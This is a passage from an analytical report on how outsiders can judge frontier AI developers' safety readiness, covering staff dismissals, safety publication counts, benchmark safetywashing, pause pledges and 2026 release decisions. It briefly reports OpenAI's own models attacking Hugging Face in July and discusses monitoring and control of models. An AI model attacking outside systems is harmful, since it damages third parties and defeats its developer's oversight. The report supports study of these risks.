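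In a similar earlier case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent the board a memo about weak security in 2023 and received a formal warning for it, by his account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal. Two such cases are too few to show a pattern of retaliation, especially without data on how often OpenAI dismisses other staff for the same offence.

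The dismissals could affect safety even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak et al. wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that nobody could now tell where the limits were. If this is right, OpenAI's researchers will share less with outside experts, whatever its managers intended. The company could reduce that effect by publishing the rule and explaining what staff may tell an evaluator such as METR.

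### How much should a resignation statement count?

People who leave a safety team know things that outsiders can't find out, but their statements deserve more weight when they describe events they witnessed, particularly if a document or a second witness could contradict them. Leike was in a good position to say whether his own team could get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo could say why he had lost confidence in OpenAI. He told Fortune it was partly because three safety-minded directors were removed after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He was guessing when he explained why other people had left.

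A statement is also more believable if the speaker has something to lose by making it. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. The three researchers dismissed in October had less to lose by going public, since they had already lost their jobs and had their reputations to defend, but that doesn't make them wrong. A critic who is raising money for a rival company may even gain from speaking out.

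Comparing developers by their employees' public statements can also be misleading. Satisfied employees rarely publish letters saying so, and large companies have more potential critics than small ones. If one employee in a hundred strongly objects to how a company handles safety, a company of 2,000 people has 20 such critics and a company of 200 has two, even if the two are equally well run. OpenAI also gets more press attention than most developers, and a lack of public resignations at a Chinese developer may reflect the risks of speaking out there.

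The tone of a departing safety leader's statement is a poor guide to how serious its criticism is. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage avoided attacking OpenAI when he left and thanked Altman, among others, for comments on a draft of his essay. Yet he wrote that no frontier developer was ready for AGI, a more serious judgement than many angrier letters contain.

Joint statements by current employees avoid some of these problems. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition in favour of pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. That is too many signatures to have come from a few people with grievances, and the signatories had jobs to lose. The petition is evidence of what they thought about the speed of development, but not of how OpenAI treats people who disagree.

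### What California's law protects

California's SB 53 protects AI employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These employees may also report violations of the act itself, and their employer can't remove these rights by contract.

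Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on their response to the person who made the report, and inform their directors every quarter. An EU directive applies more broadly, requiring organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

SB 53 protects employees who report to certain recipients, but its list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. It therefore might not have covered the conversations that Korbak says led to his dismissal. It also does not cover engineers who notice a danger but have no safety duties. From 2027, the attorney general must publish information about employees' reports each year, but only in combined form, so outsiders won't be able to compare developers.

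### What outsiders can check

Five facts about a safety leader are at least partly visible from outside. The evidence behind them varies a great deal.

| What to check | Better sign | Worse sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | A senior executive with a separate budget | A junior post, or one created under pressure | Moderate for banks that chose it; none for banks that the law compelled |
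| Reporting line | Regular direct access to the board | Reports only through the head of research or products | Thirteen banks in Aebi and colleagues' study, plus the Columbia inquiry |
| Power to stop work | Has delayed a release against executives' wishes | Can only advise | No direct test in these studies |
| Tenure | Several years, with a planned handover | Frequent changes or long vacancies | No direct test for safety leaders |
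| Treatment after dissent | Critics keep their jobs and get a reasoned answer | Dismissals without a clear public explanation | Indirect, from research on whistleblowing |

Changes in these facts are more useful than a single reading. A safety head who has just lost direct access to the board has probably lost influence too, whereas one who has always reported to a research executive may have found informal ways to reach it. How a developer treats staff after they dissent takes the longest to judge. A year after OpenAI's October dismissals, for example, an outsider could check whether its researchers still publish with people at other companies, whether METR still gets candid answers from its technical staff, and whether anyone who criticised the dismissals internally has since been promoted.

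## What does published safety research say about future readiness?

Outsiders can read a developer's safety papers in full, but not its internal memos or most of its test results. They can count the papers, sort them by topic and calculate their share of the developer's research. They can also check whether the researchers released code and data, and whether anyone else has reproduced the results.

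A rising number of safety papers means little on its own, because the whole field is growing. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020 and 5,300 in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). If a developer doubled its safety papers there over that period, their number would still have grown more slowly than the conference's total. Using safety's share of a company's papers corrects for growth, but that share also rises when the company publishes less of its other research. If a company publishes 20 safety papers among 100 and then keeps half of its other research secret, safety's share rises from 20 to 33 per cent without any extra safety work.

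### Counting companies' safety papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. Delaney, Guest and Williams found the papers by searching the companies' websites and a preprint server, and assigned each one to a single topic.

| Topic | Papers | Aim |
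|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Work out a model's beliefs and reasoning from its internal numbers |
| Robustness | 10 | Prevent failures on unusual inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Find dangerous abilities |
| Five smaller topics | 11 | Various, including honesty and removing dangerous knowledge |
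| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | Limit the damage a model can do if it doesn't act as its developer intends |

The two empty rows concern problems that could become more serious as models grow more capable. But a zero doesn't prove that nobody at these companies was working on those problems. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there, so they could have missed joint projects led by outsiders. The count is also more than two years old, and its first version left out relevant papers because of a coding error.

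Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition of safety that includes problems with products already on sale, such as bias. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With credit for joint papers divided, safety and reliability papers made up 16 per cent of the companies' output and 12 per cent of the universities'.

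Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies concentrate on training and testing models before release and neglect what happens afterwards. This doesn't show that companies are putting future systems ahead of current ones, since work before release includes training a chatbot to be polite. Neglecting what happens after release could also harm readiness, because a company that rarely studies how its current models cause harm may be slow to notice when a stronger one does.

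A more recent count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling steeply at Anthropic. These trends appear to contradict the companies' reputations, but the count left out a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. A possible explanation given in the analysis is that Anthropic has simply begun to publish more about its products.

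### Can people check the answers?

Topic counts don't separate research for current products from research for systems whose work people can't easily check. Both kinds appear under "enhancing human feedback", the largest topic in Delaney and colleagues' count. The best-known method in that topic is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. It works when raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes 100,000 lines of code overnight, raters may reward code that only looks right, an example of what researchers call the scalable oversight problem.

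One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues judged that debate was not yet developed enough to help with the models then in use, whereas training on human feedback already made chatbots less offensive. Companies also had a commercial reason to work on human feedback, because it makes models more helpful.

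A simple way to sort papers is to ask whether the method is meant to work when people can't judge the answers themselves.

| Group | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current products | The method needs people who can judge the answers | Human ratings of chatbot replies |
| Both | The method helps now and relies less on human judgement | Constitutional AI |
| Future systems | The method is meant for answers people can't judge | Weak-to-strong training |

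Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI belongs in the middle group. A model judges answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human raters. But people still have to check that the model applies the principles correctly, and that gets harder as the answers become more difficult to understand.

In OpenAI's 2023 paper on weak-to-strong training, researchers had a weaker model supervise a stronger one, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The paper came from the Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved five months later. A paper is evidence of what a company could do at the time of writing, and that can change quickly.

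Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a plan for making future systems safe. The plan is evidence that the company has thought about the problem, but evidence of readiness would have to come from later experiments that carry it out and report what failed.

### When a safety score measures general ability

Many safety papers report progress as a higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores measure anything besides general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer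 result.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Answering hard science questions (used in oversight research) | 0.78 |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
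| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its score for avoiding misconceptions rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one such benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included it only as a comparison.

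A safety property that improves with capability may still be valuable, but developers will probably get much of the improvement without special effort. Safety properties that worsen with capability are more useful for judging readiness. Stronger models were more likely to agree with whatever the user believed, and they had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A developer that reverses either trend in its next model has probably done some deliberate safety work.

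The science questions can be useful for oversight research despite this result, because they are difficult material for testing whether non-experts can get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. Ren and colleagues measured how well models answer the questions unaided, which tests ability. An experiment that uses the same questions to compare two ways of supervising a model could still teach researchers about supervision. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a discussion of the paper, also acknowledges that a benchmark may fail to capture how a safety property could diverge from capability. If so, a high correlation today doesn't guarantee that the property will keep improving in stronger models.

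Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, extended this work to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. They compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable models, ranked safest on a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. That score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can look safe because it can't do the task. On another benchmark, the same model wrongly labelled 96 per cent of harmless records as unsafe.

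The link with capability also depended on how the researchers calculated the score. On the benchmark with the harmless records, general knowledge correlated at 0.71 with accuracy across harmless and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on the harmless ones. Small samples also misled the researchers. Scores on two of the benchmarks were negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64), but almost uncorrelated across 18 (0.02). Anyone who compares frontier developers has a similarly small sample and could make the same mistake.

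A fairer test of a safety method compares the same model with and without it, which holds capability roughly constant. Some methods do well on this test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than would be expected from greater capability alone.

### Research that companies hold back

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research secret. A detailed account of how a safeguard works may help someone defeat it, and research that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, so publishing it can help competitors. When a company publishes nothing on a topic, outsiders can't tell whether it has valuable work, embarrassing results or no research at all.

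By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals to publish, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some of them said the company had held back work that showed its models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported.

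Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become considerably harder and that he had kept publishing only by forcing them through. His steady output would have suggested to outsiders that nothing was wrong. He believed Anthropic treated safety findings as something to share, though he admitted that he might have received special treatment.

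OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. Job losses have little to do with readiness, but withholding negative findings would also distort safety research. If a company tests ten safeguards and publishes only the six that work, outsiders don't learn that four failed.

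Outside evaluators could correct this if they were free to publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts, which gives readers at least some warning that a report is incomplete.

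### From a published method to a safer model

A published safety method improves a developer's readiness only if it works and the developer uses it. Few outsiders check whether these methods work. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no independent verification in any of the papers it examined. In that sample, no paper on human feedback or mechanistic interpretability, the two largest topics in Delaney and colleagues' count, tested the worst case. Worst-case tests are important for future systems because a model that behaves well on average can still cause a catastrophe.

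Developers often withhold the material that outsiders need to verify their safety claims. Suppose a company claims that its model refuses 99 per cent of attempts to get round its safeguards. To verify that, an outsider would need the attempts, the model's written principles, the grading instructions and the model itself. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) reports that for claims like this, developers typically keep the attempts secret and leave out the grading instructions. A company could let a trusted evaluator use the successful attacks privately, since publishing them all would be reckless.

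A method that works may still not reach the models that need it. Carlini pointed out that turning research into a better product is separate work done by other employees. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they used internally. This is especially worrying because a company's staff usually use its strongest models before anyone else does.

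AI also makes papers easier to write. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites research linking AI use to 36 to 60 per cent more preprints a month, depending on the server. At the lower figure, a team that used to write 20 papers a year would write 27. Some of the difference may be due to productive researchers adopting AI sooner. But a rise of that size in the number of safety papers a developer publishes is no longer good evidence that it has put more people or effort into safety.

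### Does publishing more research predict fewer accidents?

None of these studies tested whether developers that publish more safety research go on to have fewer serious failures, so the number of papers is an untested signal. The research on chemical plants, nuclear power, hospitals and banks didn't measure research output, so it doesn't answer this question either. Strauss and colleagues mention that drug companies, carmakers and airlines face independent testing and compulsory disclosure, but offer no evidence that the companies that publish the most safety papers in those industries have the safest products.

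Outsiders could learn more by tracking whether a developer uses the methods it publishes. Suppose a developer published ten methods for supervising stronger models in 2025. Outsiders could search the safety reports on its 2026 models for each method and record where the developer used it and whether it worked. If seven appear with results, including some failures, the research has probably affected how the developer builds its models. If none appear, the developer may have found that they don't work, kept their use secret or never tried them, and outsiders could reasonably ask which.

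## What do a developer's past decisions reveal?

A company can publish a paper on supervising stronger models without giving up much, but postponing a model that customers are waiting for usually means losing money, time or a lead over its rivals. Decisions to postpone a release show how a developer acted when safety competed with something else it wanted.

A company gives up nothing when it promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Companies that don't mean it can publish the same promise, so the promise does little to show which companies do. The difference appears later, when the dangerous model exists and stopping would mean losing customers to a rival. Economists call an action a costly signal when people who don't mean it would lose too much by imitating it.

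A sacrifice for safety is good evidence of a developer's priorities only if the developer chose to make it. The Dodd-Frank Act required some banks to appoint risk officers, so those appointments are weak evidence that the banks cared about risk. A developer may also delay a model because its chips arrived late, and then describe the delay as caution.

### A template for recording decisions

Decisions are easier to compare if someone records the same six facts about each. The example is the invented developer from the first section, which needed twenty tests for dangerous abilities before releasing its next model.

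| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the company decided, and which version of its rules applied | 3 March, two weeks before the planned release |
| Rule | What the company had said it would do | Finish all twenty tests before release |
| Evidence | What the deciders knew at the time | Fourteen finished tests, with none for hacking ability |
| Decider | Who decided, and who disagreed | The chief executive, against the head of safety's advice |
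| Exception | Any departure from the rule, and the reason | Six tests postponed until after release |
| Cost | Money, time or market position given up | None, since the release went ahead on schedule |

The record should include decisions in which the developer put other goals ahead of safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but added that at other times it doesn't. A list of sacrifices can't show which happens more often. The record should also compare the number of exceptions with the number of releases. Four exceptions in five releases would be alarming, while four in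 40 might reflect sensible judgement about unusual cases.

### How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's internal documents for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, which allowed them to approve exceptions. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to the schedule. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people who repeatedly get away with a departure from the design come to regard it as normal.

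Each main joint in the shuttle's boosters had two O-rings, one a backup, and hot gas was not supposed to damage either. The table uses the template to describe four of NASA's decisions.

| Date | Rule | Evidence | Decider | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas must not damage the O-rings | Erosion on the second flight | Engineers at Marshall and the booster's manufacturer | Damage accepted |
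| March 1983 | Critical seals need a working backup | Tests suggested that the backup might not seal | NASA headquarters | Requirement waived |
| February 1985 | Hot gas must not damage the O-rings | Gas got past O-rings on the coldest launch so far | Marshall and the manufacturer | Accepted, though "not desirable" |
| July 1985 to January 1986 | No launch until the problem is resolved | In a similar joint, one O-ring had failed and its backup was eroded | Marshall's booster manager | Six waivers in a row |

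A list of what NASA gave up for safety would be almost empty, because it kept flying while engineers worked on a better joint. After six waivers of the launch restriction, Challenger flew with no record of either the restriction or a waiver. The senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the restriction.

NASA treated each safe return as an argument for the next launch. When hot gas eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, for example, staff described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that the engineers didn't understand the joint.

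The evening before the launch, the manufacturer's engineers advised against flying in colder weather than on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers overruled the engineers. In Vaughan's account, the engineers' position was harder to defend because they had repeatedly called the damage acceptable in earlier reports.

A run of waivers for one recurring fault is stronger evidence than a single waiver, though Challenger is only one case. An auditor who checked only whether NASA had followed its procedures before the accident would have found most of the required signatures. Listing the exceptions by joint would have shown the same problem returning with a new justification each time. A single waiver would have meant little, since NASA also waived requirements for hundreds of other parts that did not cause the loss of a shuttle.

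### Late and missing safety reports

In 2023, Google, OpenAI and other American developers promised the White House that they would publish reports, including safety tests, on significant new models more powerful than those already available. In 2025, several reports came late or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. It published the first model card, a short report on the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI took about as long to publish a safety report on its research agent, Deep Research. It published no separate report for GPT-4.1, released in April, because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card six weeks later. It had also missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework.

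Google released a model without a safety report because it was "experimental," and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model." Google's reason was weaker, since the public can misuse an experimental model just as easily as a finished one. OpenAI had already released more capable models than GPT-4.1, so the public probably missed less information without that report. People were using both models before outsiders could check the safety tests, though a missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped them.

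One late report is a minor lapse. A growing number of exceptions would be more worrying, as with the space shuttle's O-rings before the Challenger disaster, especially if the developer kept changing its reasons for them.

### Anthropic rewrites its pause promise

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, described a duty to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

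The policy did influence the company's behaviour. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had acted slowly. One company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement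 to Business Insider.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. It also promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, compared with four in the previous 29 months. Anyone judging a decision made between those dates has to check which version applied at the time.

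### Pause pledges at other companies

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. The policies are public, though, so readers can check the changes.

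OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's weakening of its pledge is significant because the company had said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce.

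A developer that makes a pledge conditional on what its rivals do is granting itself an exception in advance. This may be more honest than making an unconditional promise it expects to break. It also means that the least careful developer can lead the others to loosen their rules, so a forecaster has to consider what competitors will do as well as what the company intends.

### Learning or retreat?

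A revised commitment can show that a company has learned. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chatbots, and could not have known which tests would still be useful in 2026. A company would not become safer by continuing to follow a test it knew to be uninformative. Anthropic openly explained the old policy's failures and changed the rule before reaching the higher danger levels.

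The same facts are also consistent with a company retreating from its commitments. A rule constrains a company most when a model is about to trigger it, so a company that is no longer willing to stop would also want to change the rule shortly beforehand. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

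Suppose a developer cuts its required tests from twenty to twelve. If the eight it drops had never distinguished dangerous models from safe ones, it has probably learned which tests are useful, but if they include a hacking test that its next model was about to fail, it is probably lowering its safety standards. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see what staff forecast, before the revision, about when each requirement would start to constrain the developer.

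Applying the old and new rules to the same models would also help show whether a revision loosened them. Experience should sometimes lead a company to tighten its rules, so a series of revisions that only loosen them looks like retreat. A developer that says it dropped a threshold because its tests were ambiguous should then spend money on better tests, so its later spending helps check the stated reason.

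The strongest evidence is what a company does when it misses a goal that is no longer binding. If Anthropic misses a security goal, slowing training until it catches up would show that the revised policy still has some force, while moving the deadline and carrying on would show that the critics were right.

### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

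On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that early tests could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed development until the safeguards were ready. By 1 September, the company had concluded from further tests that Astra was its first Critical model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

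This is fairly good evidence that the framework affects what OpenAI does, because the rule existed before the model and the company acted while the test results were still uncertain. But OpenAI judged both the evidence and its own safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, executives can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An outsider would need the original schedule to calculate how long the rule delayed Astra.

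OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results, after its own models attacked Hugging Face in July. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported on 19 August that the pause lasted two weeks for the latest models intended for release, while the largest planned run remained on hold. A week later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirmed that this run was still waiting. The company had moved staff to safety and security work and accepted significant costs and delays.

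The new monitoring continuously uses extra computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to produce their output, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI又宣布"暂缓前沿模型训练"？* (财联社, 2026). A company that keeps the monitoring running after public attention fades would show more commitment than one that pauses training for two weeks in a crisis.

The pause is weaker evidence than the Astra decision of what OpenAI would do by choice, because Altman said the incident had forced the company to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests its staff were unsure before.

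Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI is rewriting its framework. The requirement to protect a Critical model during development has now burdened the company, so whether OpenAI keeps it will be informative.

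### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

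The February revision had removed the promise to pause, so Anthropic appears to have chosen this delay freely. That supports the view that the company had learned from its old policy and had not abandoned caution. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, put the effect much lower. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the group's model, the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or between 5 and 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The delay affects one training run while the company's other research continues.

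Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. This measure sounds smaller than the other, but it could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model.

Lifland's estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic gains in security. If the six weeks prevent someone from stealing the model, they could matter far more than a delay of two or three days. The estimate also doesn't measure the cost to Anthropic, which is hard for outsiders to see. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect the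 delay to do much harm, though other news can also move a share price.

A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how anyone could know that the pause was a real delay, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose such a deception. A training schedule from before the decision would be better evidence than either guess.

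The table applies the template to the main decisions of 2026.

| Decision | Rule | Evidence | Decider | Exception | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause promise, February | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Ambiguous tests, slow regulation, competition | Anthropic | The promise itself removed | Some loss of trust |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August | Protect a Critical model during development | Tests could not rule out Critical | Executives, with advice from a safety group | None announced | Delay of unknown length |
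| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, announced in August | Stricter security after the July incident | The incident, plus Astra's results | OpenAI | Smaller runs continued | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced in November | A higher internal standard | Its own judgement of its security and alignment | Anthropic | Other research continued | At least six weeks |

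Company announcements leave the "decider" column weakest. They seldom name the people who made the decision and almost never mention who argued against it.

### Who can see the records?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe the role of outside evaluators. Failing to publish a report at release, as happened in 2025, would now be illegal for any model the law covers. Because the law now requires these reports, publishing one on time is weaker evidence that a company is willing to be open.

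A developer that makes a material change to its framework under SB 53 must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The public can therefore see when a developer weakens its framework, though the law doesn't forbid it. Developers must also give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public doesn't see these summaries. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep a complete copy for five years.

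Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their frameworks and detailed reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office, but publish summaries only where necessary. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Under the code, signatories should also promote a healthy "risk culture". Examples include leaders who set the right tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys should show that employees feel comfortable raising concerns, and employees should use the internal reporting channels. These resemble the signals that had some predictive value in chemical plants, nuclear plants and research on whistleblowing. If the AI Office collected the results in the same form every year, it could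 test whether they predict anything at AI developers.

Outside evaluators now work inside two companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

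OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Readers can't easily tell whether a removed passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing decision, so it would help if evaluators stated how much a company had removed and whether the removals affected their conclusions.

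Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the comparison with banking when Amodei proposed it in September. He argued that bank examiners have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR has no such power behind it. He is right that METR can't make Anthropic stop, but it can establish facts that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. For example, it could compare Anthropic's training schedule from before the November decision with how the company used its computers until January, and report whether the delay was real without revealing how the model works.

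## How well do outside scorecards predict behaviour?

A regulator or job applicant who can't follow every resignation, paper and delayed release may turn to a scorecard, in which an outside body grades developers on a fixed set of safety practices. A scorecard saves reading, but it reduces many separate judgements to one letter. It is useful as a forecast only if companies with better grades later behave better.

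### How the AI Safety Index works

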